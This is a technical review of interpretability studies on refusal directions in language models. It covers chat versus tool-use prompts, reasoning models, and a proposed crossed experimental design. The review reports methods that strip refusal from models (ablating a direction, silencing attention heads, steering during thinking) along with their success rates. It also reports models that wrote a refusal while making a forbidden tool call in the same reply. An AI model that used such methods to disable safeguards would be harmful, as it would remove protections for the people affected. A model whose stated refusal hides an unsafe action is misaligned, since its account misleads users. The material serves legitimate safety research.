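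They measured the result with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen refused request has a higher projection $p$ than a randomly chosen request the model complied with, with ties counting as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P(p_{\text{refused}}>p_{\text{complied}})+\tfrac{1}{2}P(p_{\text{refused}}=p_{\text{complied}})$$

Suppose three refused requests have projections of 5, 4 and 2, and two requests that were not refused have projections of 3 and 1. If we pair each refused request with each of the others, the refused one has the higher projection in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

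The refusal axis from each tool condition predicted refusal in the other with an AUROC of 0.78 to 1.00, compared with 0.81 to 1.00 in its own. The axis transfers well between being shown a tool and being told to use it, but both prompts contain the tools, so these figures don't measure transfer from ordinary chats. Six of the eight models answered too few harmful requests in chat for a chat refusal axis to be estimated. In the other two, the chat and tool axes became less similar in deeper layers. By the end of the network, their cosine similarity, divided by the similarity between two estimates from the same setting, was 0.40 in Ministral-3 8B and 0.25 in Llama-3.1 70B.

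Rodríguez and colleagues also asked how much of the internal change happens when the model only sees the tools. They averaged the two axes into one and computed the mean projection $\pi$ in three conditions:

$$f=\frac{\pi_{\text{exposure}}-\pi_{\text{reference}}}{\pi_{\text{action}}-\pi_{\text{reference}}}$$

If the means were 10 in the reference, 4 under exposure and 2 under action, $f$ would be 0.75. They plot this fraction for each model and conclude that most of the shift occurs before anyone tells the model to act.

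This measure is of limited use because the prompts for tool exposure 1 and tool action share their system prompt and tool list, while the reference prompt has neither. Activations under exposure would therefore probably be closer to those under action along almost any direction, including ones unrelated to refusal. Computing $f$ along random directions would provide a baseline. Rodríguez and colleagues ran a similar control for their harm direction and found that, between chat and tool prompts, activations shifted about as much along it as along a typical random direction.

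### Similar harm scores, different replies

A harm direction is easier to compare between chats and tool prompts than a refusal axis, because computing it doesn't require the model to answer any harmful requests. The harm direction from chats separated harmful from benign requests in tool prompts with an AUROC of 0.758 to 0.913, and the one from tool prompts separated them in chats with an AUROC of 0.732 to 0.941. But the cosine similarity between the two directions was only 0.22 to 0.71.

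AUROC depends only on the order of the projections, so it can't show whether the same projection leads to the same reply in both settings. Rodríguez and colleagues found that, among the third of requests that scored lowest for harm, refusal rates at similar scores differed by 43 to 98 percentage points between chat and tools. They conclude that the models still detect harm when tools are present but refuse only at a higher level of harm.

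In the seven dense models (all except gpt-oss, which sends each token through only some of its parts), tool prompts usually had lower harm scores than the matching chat prompts. Correcting for that would increase the difference in thresholds, so a general shift in the scores doesn't explain it.

A more serious problem is that harm was read at the last prompt token, where the harm and refusal directions were closely aligned, with cosine similarities of 0.76 to 0.97 after allowing for noise in the estimates. The harm score may therefore already include part of the decision to refuse. Reading harm at the end of the request itself, as Zhao and colleagues did, would better test whether the model's recognition of harm stays the same while its response changes.

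Rodríguez and colleagues computed a refusal direction from chat and tool prompts together, then removed it at increasing strengths. Wherever refusal broke down in both settings, it did so at a lower strength with tools. This is some causal evidence that one direction can affect refusal in both settings. The researchers treat the difference in strength as only suggestive, because the direction may fit one setting better than the other.

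They also found groups of late-layer neurons that contribute more to the harm signal in one setting than in the other. In all seven dense models, silencing a setting's own group reduced the harm projection in that setting more than silencing the other group did. But they chose the neurons for that contribution and measured only the projection, not the model's replies. Attention heads didn't show the same pattern consistently.

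### A chat direction tested on tool calls

*Behavior Beyond Text* tests transfer from chat to tool use. The researchers wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched sets of three. Each set had a chat prompt without tools, an ordinary prompt with tools, and a more insistent prompt with tools. Each of five models received 384 harmful sets. A tool call counted as unsafe if it broke one of 20 fixed rules, for example by requesting protected data.

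In the ordinary tool version, models made unsafe calls for between 10% (Command R7B) and 52% (Qwen3 14B) of the harmful requests they refused in chat. In two printed examples, Gemma 3 27B wrote a refusal and made the forbidden call in the same reply. A verbal refusal is therefore not a reliable sign that a model won't make an unsafe tool call.

The researchers computed a direction as the difference between mean activations on harmful and benign chat prompts at the last prompt token. They projected activations from tool prompts onto this direction to predict unsafe calls, and tested its effects with directional ablation, activation addition and activation patching. The table includes the ablation and patching results.

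| Model | AUROC for unsafe tool calls | Chat refusal before and after removing the direction | Unsafe calls prevented by patching | Cosine between chat and tool directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.81 | 78% → 94% | 24% | 0.74 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.76 | 49% → 33% | 20% | 0.77 |
| Command R7B | 0.77 | 68% → 33% | 34% | 0.39 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.79 | 66% → 100% | 90% | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.86 | 71% → 59% | 13% | 0.21 |

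The removal test used 240 harmful chat prompts per model. The patching test used 300 harmful tool prompts and set the component along the refusal direction to its value in the matching chat prompt. The researchers don't state a sample size for the AUROC values. The removal figure for Gemma uses an adjusted direction because removing the original one produced too much broken text.

A lower projection onto the refusal direction predicted an unsafe call in every model, but restoring the projection prevented fewer than half of the unsafe calls in four of the five models. In Gemma it prevented 90%, but Gemma had made only about 40 unsafe calls, and they were nearly always prevented because the model stopped calling tools. Of the calls that the patched models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. The direction seems to affect whether a model calls a tool much more than which call it makes.

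The AUROC may also largely reflect whether the model calls a tool at all. In ordinary tool prompts, 73% to 100% of the harmful requests that led to a tool call produced an unsafe one, so predicting an unsafe call was almost the same as predicting any call. The last prompt token comes just before the model either begins a sentence or opens a call, so a late-layer activation there could contain information about the first token of the response.

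### Predicting without controlling

A direction found in one prompt format has predictive transfer if projections onto it separate refused from accepted requests in another format. It has causal transfer if changing the activations along it changes the model's behaviour there. Predictive transfer doesn't guarantee causal transfer.

A simple linear model shows why. Suppose that, with tools in the prompt, a request with harm level $h$ moves the activation along a vector $\mathbf v$, and that later layers compute a refusal score with a vector $\mathbf w$:

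$$\mathbf x=\mathbf x_0+h\mathbf v,\qquad \text{refusal score}=\mathbf w^{\mathsf T}\mathbf x$$

Let $\hat{\mathbf r}$ be the refusal direction extracted from chats. If $\hat{\mathbf r}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf v$ and $\mathbf w^{\mathsf T}\mathbf v$ are both positive, the projection onto $\hat{\mathbf r}$ and the refusal score both rise with $h$, so the projection predicts refusal. But adding $\alpha\hat{\mathbf r}$ to the activation changes the score by $\alpha\,\mathbf w^{\mathsf T}\hat{\mathbf r}$, which can be close to zero or even negative. The projection onto the chat direction can therefore track harm even if later layers don't use it.

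Llama-3.1 70B comes closest to this case. Its chat direction had the highest AUROC of the five models and the weakest effect under patching. Adding tools didn't measurably lower its mean projection, but did lower it in the other four models (96 prompts each). In Llama, the projection helps predict which requests will lead to unsafe calls, but it doesn't explain why adding tools makes the model less safe.

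The increases in Qwen and Gemma need another explanation, because the researchers removed the direction in the same chat format they had taken it from. Removing a random direction hardly changed refusal in either model, so the increases weren't a general effect of ablation. They may have occurred because setting the component to zero moves the activation far from its usual value. The researchers partly addressed this by first taking the average activation out of the direction, and refusal still rose, to 95% in Qwen and 100% in Gemma.

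Their choice of layer may matter more. In each model, they picked the layer with the longest difference vector, which was always 81% to 84% of the way through. Those layers fall in the last fifth of the network, which Arditi and colleagues excluded from their search. Only the Command R direction passes Arditi and colleagues' side-effects test, and removing that direction lowered refusal the most.

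These results therefore don't show that Qwen or Gemma lacks a direction that controls refusal. In Qwen, adding the vector even raised the refusal rate on benign chat prompts from 0% to 33%. Four of the 21 Qwen layers that the researchers considered did pass the side-effects test, as did 11 of 41 in Llama, so they could repeat the experiment at those layers. None of the layers considered in Gemma and Mistral passed.

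Removing directions other than the refusal direction can also lower refusal. In a control run on Llama, removing the chat direction lowered refusal from 69% to 62%. Removing the direction of the model's average activation, which is computed without contrasting harmful and benign requests, lowered it to 34%.

### More text or a different task?

Neither study used a length-matched control, which would add as much text as the tool list without giving the model any tools. The agentic framing of Rodríguez and colleagues, which adds a paragraph of system text, is a partial substitute. It changed refusal by between −2.4 and +8.2 points, so a changed role and a little more text are not enough to cause the drop. But the paragraph is much shorter than a list of seven or more tools, so length or technical formatting could still contribute.

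Rodríguez and colleagues also ran a smaller test with 250 scenarios about private information, using the same system prompt with and without tool use. Refusal fell by 4 to 99 points with tool use, although the smallest drop, in gpt-oss, could be due to chance. The effect therefore doesn't require a change in the written system prompt. However, the tool descriptions and the final instruction still changed together, so this test can't separate their effects.

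In *Behavior Beyond Text*, the tool prompts mention tools and the chat prompts don't, so tool availability and prompt wording also change together. The researchers acknowledge that they can't attribute the remaining failures to the tools themselves.

The task also changes, because AgentHarm's tasks require actions that a model can't carry out without tools. In the reference condition, the models refused between 30% and 82% of *benign* requests for any reason, so some refusals of harmful requests may also have had little to do with harm. Refusals in which missing tools were the only stated reason made up at most 5% of replies to harmful requests, but in Qwen3 32B and both Llama models, 43% to 71% of replies were refusals with no stated reason.

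Refusal rates for benign requests in the tool conditions would help show how much of the apparent loss of safety comes from the model now being able to do the task. This explanation would account for much of the drop in refusals of harmful requests if benign refusals fell as much, but only part of it if they fell less.

To isolate the effect of the text, researchers could replace the descriptions of relevant tools with equally long descriptions of tools that are useless for the request, such as a unit converter. A similar drop in refusal would point to the added text or the general presence of tools. A much smaller drop would suggest that the model responds to being able to carry out the request.

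Llama models allow another control, because Meta reports similar results whether the tool list is in the system turn or the user's message. Moving the list would keep its length and the available actions constant. Llama-3.1 70B, the only model in both studies, had low cosine similarities between its chat and tool directions on all three sets of requests: 0.26 on AgentHarm, 0.19 on the privacy scenarios and 0.21 in *Behavior Beyond Text*. If the similarity rose when the list moved to the system turn, part of the apparent change in the direction would come from where the template puts the tools.

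## Reasoning models: when thinking separates the request from the reply

Reasoning models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, after the request and before the answer. Studies of ordinary chat models examine the tokens just before the reply, but a chain of thought can put hundreds of tokens between those tokens and the reply.

### Where thinking starts and ends

Qwen3 and the DeepSeek-R1 models put their thinking between an opening and a closing marker. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss uses named channels instead. According to *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation* (2025), gpt-oss usually reasons in an analysis channel that users don't see, then opens a final channel for the answer.

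| Format | Last prompt token | Last token before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, thinking on | line break after "assistant" | end of the thinking block |
| Qwen3, thinking off | end of the empty thinking block | the same token |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled models | line break after the opening marker | line break after the closing marker |
| gpt-oss | "assistant" in the header | marker that opens the final message |

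"The final position" can therefore mean the end of the prompt or the end of thinking. In Qwen3, these are the same position only when thinking is off. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that Qwen3's developers trained both modes into the same model, which learned to answer directly after the empty thinking block that the template inserts when thinking is off. The "last prompt token", where Epifantsev and colleagues read Qwen3-8B, therefore differs between the two modes.

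The switch doesn't change any tokens up to and including the line break after "assistant". Because of causal attention, the activations at that line break are identical in both modes. Any direction computed there from the same two sets of prompts is also identical, though its effect on the reply can differ. The end of the thinking block also has the same tokens in both modes, but its activations can differ because the block contains a chain of thought in one mode and is empty in the other.

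An empty thinking block doesn't stop all reasoning. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 4,062 tokens on a set of competition mathematics problems with thinking off and 11,394 with it on. Much of the reasoning had moved into the reply. This may matter less for refusal, since refusing a request probably takes less reasoning than solving a mathematics problem.

### A direction read during thinking

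Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Reasoning Models using Internal Representations*, looked for the point at which refusal is determined in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama 3 model trained to imitate the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They gave it harmful requests from AdvBench and scored its final answers from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, which automatically rates how much harmful help a reply gives. They kept only the 81 examples in which the model clearly refused or clearly complied.

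They averaged each example's activations over either the first 150 tokens of thinking or the last three template tokens (the assistant marker, the opening thinking marker and a line break). They then trained a classifier at each layer to predict whether the model would refuse. Classifiers trained on the thinking tokens were more accurate, although the paper shows the accuracies only in a plot. In a two-dimensional view of the layer 17 activations, refusals and compliance formed separate groups during thinking but overlapped at the template tokens.

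Yamaguchi and colleagues computed a difference-in-means vector from layer 17 activations during thinking. They call it the "caution" direction because it was strongest where the model wrote about legal and ethical risks. When they added it on requests the model had answered, the average harmfulness score fell from 0.93 to 0.24. The score still fell to 0.34 when they added the vector only during thinking, which is good evidence that activations during thinking can determine the reply.

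Their conclusion that the model decides during thinking and *not* at the end of the prompt is less secure. A quarter of 81 examples leaves about 20 for testing, so an accuracy of 90% would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The comparison also favours the thinking tokens. The model samples its words partly at random, so the same request can lead to a refusal in one run and an answer in another. If a request leads to refusal with probability $q$, no classifier that reads only the prompt can be right about it more often than

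$$\max(q,\,1-q)$$

By the time the model has written 150 tokens, some of this randomness has already been resolved, and the text may already express caution. Better accuracy during thinking therefore doesn't show that the end of the prompt lacks a signal about refusal.

A later, larger version of the study partly corrects for this. For the end-of-prompt direction, it uses only requests for which at least 80% of 25 replies had the same outcome. It also chooses the best layer for each direction separately, which gives layers 15 to 17 for the end of the prompt and 19 to 23 for thinking. The table shows the percentage of replies to 487 held-out prompts that counted as refusals, including unfinished ones.

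| Model | No intervention | End-of-prompt direction removed | Thinking direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 7B | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |

The end-of-prompt direction also affects refusal in all four models. In distilled Qwen and Qwen3, its effect is about as strong as that of the thinking direction. In the original study, the end-of-prompt direction from layer 17 had almost no effect in distilled Llama. The change in labels and layer may explain much of that difference.

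The two directions generally had low cosine similarity, so quite different vectors can affect refusal in the same model. But the researchers removed each direction at every token, as Arditi and colleagues did, so the results don't show where refusal is determined.

### A drop at the end of thinking

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, tracked a refusal signal from the first prompt token to the end of thinking. They trained a linear probe on last-layer activations and called its output the refusal score. For the activation $\mathbf h_j$ at position $j$,

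$$\text{refusal score}_j=\sigma(\mathbf w^{\mathsf T}\mathbf h_j+b)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The training examples had the same format as the test examples, with a prompt, a chain of thought and the tokens that close the thinking block. Yin and colleagues trained the probe only on the last of these tokens, then applied it at every position. It was more than 95% accurate on held-out examples.

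In poorly aligned models, the score for harmful requests rose gradually, levelled off during thinking and then dropped sharply at the closing thinking marker and the line breaks around it. The drop appeared in DeepSeek-R1 models distilled into Qwen 7B and Llama 8B, and was larger in deeper layers. Phi and Qwen3-Thinking models, which were safer, showed little or no drop.

The closing tokens probably don't cause the drop by themselves. When the researchers cut the thinking short and inserted the same closing tokens, the drop was smaller and the model refused more often. Harmless requests didn't show the drop, but that is weaker evidence because their scores may already have been too low to fall much.

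Yin and colleagues interpret the high score during thinking as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses. The probe can't establish this, because its training data contrasted harmful requests that the model refused with harmless ones that it answered. Its score may therefore reflect the harmfulness of the request during thinking, and whether the model is about to refuse at the closing tokens. Zhao and colleagues found a similar difference between the last instruction token and the last prompt token in ordinary chat models. A probe trained only on harmful requests, some refused and some answered, would better test whether the model first intends to refuse.

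To find the source of the drop, Yin and colleagues applied the probe to each attention head's output separately. A few heads, mostly in deeper layers, lowered the refusal score. Silencing 3% of the heads brought the rate of harmful replies below 10%. For comparison, the two distilled models normally gave harmful replies to about 32% of JailbreakBench requests.

This is good causal evidence that the heads weaken refusal, but weaker evidence that they do so at the closing tokens, because the equation for silencing a head applies to every position. Silencing them only at the closing tokens, with the thinking text fixed, would directly test whether they act there.

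### How much thinking leaves undecided

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) argue in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* that thinking rarely changes whether a model refuses. They studied Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b. A probe on the last-layer activation at the first thinking token predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. The text of that token was almost useless for prediction.

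They also sampled eight thinking traces per prompt, cut each one at several points and generated eight final answers from each cut. If a share $q$ of the answers are refusals, the disagreement between them is

$$4q(1-q)$$

This measure is 0 when all eight answers have the same outcome, and averages 0.875 if each outcome is a coin flip. After the first 20% of the thinking, it was below 0.2 in every model. Later thinking therefore seldom reversed the outcome, though the model could have decided during that first 20%.

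The disagreement with Yamaguchi and colleagues may partly reflect the choice of models. In the later version of their paper, they measured how much harmfulness scores varied between replies to the same request. The average standard deviation was 0.212 in distilled Llama, 0.105 in Qwen3-8B and 0.045 in gpt-oss-20b. When they held the chain of thought fixed, it fell to 0.108, 0.065 and 0.003. For one request to distilled Llama, two of five thinking traces always led to refusal and the other three almost always led to compliance. Thinking thus influences the outcome more in distilled Llama than in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, the two models that both groups studied.

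Ri and colleagues also measured how far apart eventual refusals and eventual compliance were at each point in the thinking. They divided the squared distance between the two averages by the variation within the groups:

$$J(t)=\frac{\lVert\boldsymbol\mu_{R}(t)-\boldsymbol\mu_{C}(t)\rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}\boldsymbol\Sigma_W(t)}$$

The separation was high at the start, fell during thinking and rose again at the end. Tokens in the middle vary much more than those at either end, which increases the denominator of the separation measure and so lowers its value. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model stopped representing the outcome.

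The signal was weak until it peaked sharply near the end of the prompt. Ri and colleagues say they left out the template tokens because these are the same in every prompt, so the peak seems to be in the last part of the request. But activations at those tokens still differ between requests, so including them would show whether the signal is stronger at the end of the request or in the assistant header.

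Switching thinking on or off doesn't have a consistent effect on refusal. In the study by Ri and colleagues, 70% to 97% of prompts kept the same majority outcome. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) found that thinking increased harmful answers from Qwen3 models across sizes. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that thinking made the smallest and largest Qwen3 models riskier but the middle-sized ones safer. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), non-compliance rates changed by at most 1.5 points in two Qwen3 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3.

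The wording of refusals can change even when their frequency doesn't. In Qwen3-32B, thinking reduced unexplained refusals from 18.3% to 8.9%, while ethical explanations became more common. If refusals are identified by stock phrases, this change in wording could look like a change in how often the model refuses.

### Keeping, removing or rewriting the thinking

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) compared two directions in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one from the end of the instruction tokens and one from the end of thinking. They found each direction by comparing harmful and harmless requests, then steered the model away from refusal on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused.

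| Direction used for steering | Thinking | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | original | 0% |
| End of instruction | original, kept fixed | 39% |
| End of thinking | original, kept fixed | 43% |
| End of instruction | removed | 70% |
| End of instruction | written during steering | 94% |
| None | taken from a steered run | 48% |

With the original thinking fixed, the two directions had similar effects. Yang and colleagues don't report the cosine between them, so they may not be the same vector. Letting the model rewrite its thinking had a much larger effect, and the rewritten text changed almost half the outcomes even without steering. Refusal in this model therefore depends on both its activations and its written thinking.

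The 70% figure is harder to interpret because the table has no run that omits both steering and thinking. Removing the thinking may itself have made the model more compliant. The steering results are also the highest rates found in a search over layers, so they may look somewhat stronger than they would on new requests.

The 94% is surprising because Yamaguchi and colleagues had originally found that an end-of-prompt direction had almost no effect in the same model. One likely reason for the difference is that Yang and colleagues contrasted harmful requests with harmless ones, while Yamaguchi and colleagues contrasted refused and answered requests that were all harmful. An end-of-prompt direction could represent harm well without predicting which harmful requests the model will refuse.

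Refusal was also hard to measure. Yang and colleagues labelled 50 replies by hand and found that matching stock phrases caught only 36% of the refusals, while a safety classifier caught 84%.

### Reading gpt-oss before its analysis channel

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares gpt-oss-20b with three ordinary chat models. It measures activations at the last prompt token in gpt-oss and at the token before the assistant header in the chat models. At these positions, activations in all four models vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions. In the three chat models, this is far fewer than at ordinary text tokens.

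When gpt-oss writes an analysis first, it processes many more tokens between the end of the prompt and its final answer, and Reblitz-Richardson reports that this reasoning can lead it into or out of a refusal. The study's description of the end of the prompt as the last position the model reads before committing to a reply therefore doesn't fit this case. Activations there still fall in a narrow range in each model, but that similarity doesn't show that the models' replies are determined at corresponding points.

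The marker that opens gpt-oss's final message would be a closer match, because the answer starts immediately after it. Reading both positions would show whether a refusal signal is already present at the end of the prompt and how much the analysis changes it.

### What the last prompt token can tell us

A direction taken from the last prompt token means something different in a reasoning model than in an ordinary chat model. In a chat model, the activation at that token produces the first word of the reply, so the direction may partly reflect the "I" that opens many refusals. In a reasoning model with thinking on, the activation produces the first token of the thinking or a marker that opens it. The direction is then less likely to reflect the wording of a refusal, but it is also less useful for predicting what the model will do after thinking.

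In a reasoning model, the end of thinking is a closer match than the end of the prompt to a chat model's last prompt token, because the answer comes next. The match isn't exact, because activations at the end of thinking also depend on what the model has just written. A study comparing refusal directions across the two kinds of model should therefore report results at both positions in the reasoning model.

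Qwen3 allows a fairly clean comparison. Researchers could extract a refusal direction at the line break after "assistant", another at the end of a full thinking block and a third at the end of an empty block, then test all three with thinking on and off. If the first direction affected refusal only with thinking off, the chain of thought would be overriding or replacing that direction's signal. If it worked in both modes, researchers could add it only at the prompt tokens to see whether its influence lasts through the thinking.

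A second comparison could separate the decision to refuse from the detection of harm. Researchers could sample many replies to each harmful request and keep the requests that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. The prompt activations would be identical in every run, so any difference between refused and answered runs would have to arise after the prompt. For each request, researchers could subtract the average activation of the answered runs from that of the refused runs at the end of thinking, then average these differences across requests. A high cosine similarity with the last-prompt direction would suggest that the model represents refusal similarly before and after thinking. A low one would suggest that the earlier direction represents something else, such as harm. Distilled Llama would be a good model to start with because its replies to the same request vary more than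 those of Qwen3-8B or gpt-oss-20b.

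## How to test whether a refusal result survives a change of format

Many of the studies above extract a refusal direction in a single format, and some that compare formats change several things at once. A crossed experiment separates the effects of these changes. Researchers give the model the same requests under every combination of template and system prompt, record activations at every candidate token position, extract a direction under each combination and test it under all the others.

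### What to cross

The candidate positions are the last instruction token and all the post-instruction tokens. Reading more positions costs almost nothing, because a single run produces the activations at all of them. The system prompts need more planning:

| System prompt | What the model reads | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| None | no system text and no system markers | the baseline |
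| Empty | system markers with nothing between them | the markers |
| Minimal | one neutral sentence | having any instruction at all |
| Default | the text that the model's developer supplies | the developer's wording |
| Safety-worded | instructions to avoid harm | the safety content |
| Irrelevant | neutral text with as many tokens as the safety prompt | added length |

Not every model allows all six conditions. Qwen2.5's template inserts a default system prompt, so a true "none" condition requires editing the template to remove it. Gemma 2's template has no system markers, so an empty system prompt can't be tested separately from no system prompt.

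Crossing the factors also shows whether the effect of one depends on another. Gupta and Tanwisuth crossed eight families of system prompt with three levels of clarity and wrote three versions of each combination. Adding a rule for uncertain cases did not uniformly increase the behaviour that each prompt family was designed to produce. Changing one factor at a time could have missed this.

Four templates and six system prompts make 24 combinations, so a full table for one reading position has 576 cells. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless test requests per cell, the table requires 115,200 replies. Starting with the native template alone reduces this to 36 cells and 7,200 replies, and avoids the need to match tokens across templates.

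### Building the transfer table

Each row of the transfer table is the format in which researchers extracted a direction, and each column is the format in which they tested it. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, built tables like this for function vectors, which make a model perform a simple task such as giving a word's antonym. Each task had eight wordings, which gave 56 ordered pairs of different wordings per task and 4,032 across 12 tasks and six models.

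In the base version of Llama-3.1 8B, the vectors for the most successful tasks lost less than 0.10 in accuracy under a new wording. The largest loss was 0.176, for translation from English to Spanish, and came mainly from a few wordings that had produced weak vectors. A weak row in the table can therefore mean that extraction failed, rather than that a good direction failed to transfer. The diagonal, where the two formats are the same, helps to distinguish the two cases. Nadaf varied the wording of the task, not the chat template, so the design is more relevant to refusal than the numbers are.

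A raw effect can also mislead because some formats make a model harder to steer with any vector. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, compare a transferred vector with the one extracted in the test format. For refusal, their measure becomes

$$T_{A\to B}=\frac{E(\mathbf r_A;B)}{E(\mathbf r_B;B)}$$

where $E(\mathbf r;B)$ is the change in refusal when researchers intervene with $\mathbf r$ in format $B$. If removing $B$'s own direction lowers refusal by 60 percentage points and removing $A$'s lowers it by 45, then $T_{A\to B}=0.75$. The ratio becomes unstable when the denominator is small, so Tan and colleagues excluded cases where the vector had little effect in its own format. A paper should print the raw effects beside the ratios.

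They tested steering vectors on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours and attitudes, using Llama-2 7B and Qwen1.5 14B. Vectors that worked well in their own prompt setting usually worked well in others too (rank correlations of 0.89 in Llama-2 and 0.69 in Qwen). Transfer was somewhat worse between settings in which the unsteered model behaved differently, but this relationship was weak (rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.46). If refusal follows the same pattern, safety-worded prompts will be among the hardest cases because they are meant to change behaviour.

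### What a system prompt does to the difference-in-means

Take one layer and one position. Let $\boldsymbol\mu_H$ and $\boldsymbol\mu_B$ be the average activations for harmful and harmless requests without a system prompt, so that $\mathbf r=\boldsymbol\mu_H-\boldsymbol\mu_B$. Adding the system prompt shifts the activation for each request by some vector. If the average shifts for the two groups are $\bar{\mathbf s}_H$ and $\bar{\mathbf s}_B$, the new difference-in-means is

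$$\mathbf r'=(\boldsymbol\mu_H+\bar{\mathbf s}_H)-(\boldsymbol\mu_B+\bar{\mathbf s}_B)=\mathbf r+(\bar{\mathbf s}_H-\bar{\mathbf s}_B)$$

This holds however complicated the network is, because each shift is the measured difference between two runs on the same request. A shift $\bar{\mathbf s}$ common to both groups cancels out of the vector, but it moves every projection onto the direction by $\hat{\mathbf r}^{\mathsf T}\bar{\mathbf s}$. A shift that differs between the groups changes the vector.

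This toy example uses made-up, two-dimensional activations. Without a system prompt, harmful requests average (4, 0) and harmless ones average (0, 0). The direction between them is (4, 0), and a threshold of 2 on the first coordinate separates the groups. One system prompt adds (3, 1) to both groups. Another also adds (3, 1) to both, plus (0, 4) to harmful requests only.

| Format | Harmful mean | Harmless mean | Direction | Cosine with the original | Midpoint on the first coordinate |
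|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | (4, 0) | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| Same shift for both groups | (7, 1) | (3, 1) | (4, 0) | 1 | 5 |
| Extra shift for harmful requests | (7, 5) | (3, 1) | (4, 4) | 0.71 | 5 |

In the second row, the direction is unchanged, but harmless requests are now at 3, above the old threshold. If the model's later layers apply that threshold, the model will refuse harmless requests. If they adjust for the shift, it will answer them, and only the researcher's classifier will be wrong. The researcher can tell which has happened by reading the model's replies. Zheng and colleagues found that Llama-2 refused more harmless questions when given safety prompts. This fits an unadjusted threshold, since the prompts moved harmful and harmless questions in similar directions.

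In the third row, the cosine is

$$\frac{4\times4+0\times4}{4\times\sqrt{4^2+4^2}}\approx0.71$$

The old direction separates the group averages by four units, as it did without a system prompt. After researchers remove it, the groups still differ by four units on the second coordinate. Whether the model keeps refusing depends on whether its later layers use that coordinate, and the cosine doesn't measure that.

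Cosine also ignores length. If the extra shift for harmful requests had been (4, 0), the difference-in-means would have doubled to (8, 0), and its cosine with the original would have been 1. The harmful and harmless means would have been twice as far apart in that format, so a paper should report the lengths of the vectors too.

### Refusal needs a reference point

The same shift affects what it means to remove a direction. Ordinary directional ablation treats zero as the absence of refusal. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, argue that this has no general justification, because typical activations can lie far from zero. They measure refusal relative to a reference activation $\mathbf v_0$:

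$$\alpha(\mathbf x)=\frac{\mathbf r^{\mathsf T}(\mathbf x-\mathbf v_0)}{\lVert\mathbf r\rVert^2}$$

An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and here the constant comes from $\mathbf v_0$. If the reference is the average harmless activation, harmless requests average 0 and harmful ones 1. With the old reference, harmless requests in the toy example's second row get 0.75 and harmful ones get 1.75. Updating the reference to (3, 1) returns these values to 0 and 1.

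Their editing method, ACE, which resets the component to its harmless average, can then add a chosen amount of the direction:

$$\mathbf x'=\mathbf x-\hat{\mathbf r}\hat{\mathbf r}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf x+\hat{\mathbf r}\hat{\mathbf r}^{\mathsf T}\boldsymbol\mu_B+\alpha\mathbf r$$

With $\alpha=1$, the component matches the average for harmful requests. In the toy example's original format, ordinary ablation gives the same result as ACE with $\alpha=0$, because the harmless average is zero. After the common shift, ablation moves an average harmful request to (0, 1), which is three units below that format's harmless average of (3, 1) on the first coordinate. A failed ablation might therefore be due to the wrong reference point rather than the wrong direction.

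Marshall and colleagues found that the choice of reference can matter a lot. In a version of RWKV, a recurrent network, ordinary ablation produced nonsense, while ACE produced coherent text. In Llama-3 8B, replies depended less on whether the request was harmful under ACE than when the vector was simply added. They varied the requests but not the system prompt, so a crossed experiment would extend their test.

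Each transferred direction should be tested twice, once with the reference from its original format and once with the reference from the new format. If it works only with the new reference, the direction has survived the change of format but the reference point has shifted. Estimating the new reference requires only harmless requests.

### Measure four kinds of change separately

Cosine similarity measures how similar the directions from two formats are, but it needs a baseline. Researchers can get one by splitting the requests in half, extracting a direction from each half in the same format and comparing the two. If the similarity across formats is no lower than this baseline, it gives little evidence that the change of format altered the direction.

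Researchers should compare difference vectors rather than raw activations, which can look alike just because the prompts share a template. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) used matched controls for this reason. In all six models and at every layer, raw activations for the two kinds of refusal were less similar than those for the controls. But after the control activations were subtracted, the two refusal directions were closely aligned, with projections of 0.92 to 0.95 onto a common direction at the peak layer. If the common direction is the average of the two unit vectors, the cosine between them is about 0.69 to 0.81, so projections onto a shared direction shouldn't be compared directly with pairwise cosines.

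Cosine similarity is also a poor substitute for testing behaviour. In Nadaf's experiments, it explained at most an extra 1.1% of the variance in transfer once the task was known. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that seven types of training prompt produced different directions, but that their steering performance was correlated across datasets. Neither result is specific to refusal, but both are good reasons not to infer from a low cosine that transfer has failed.

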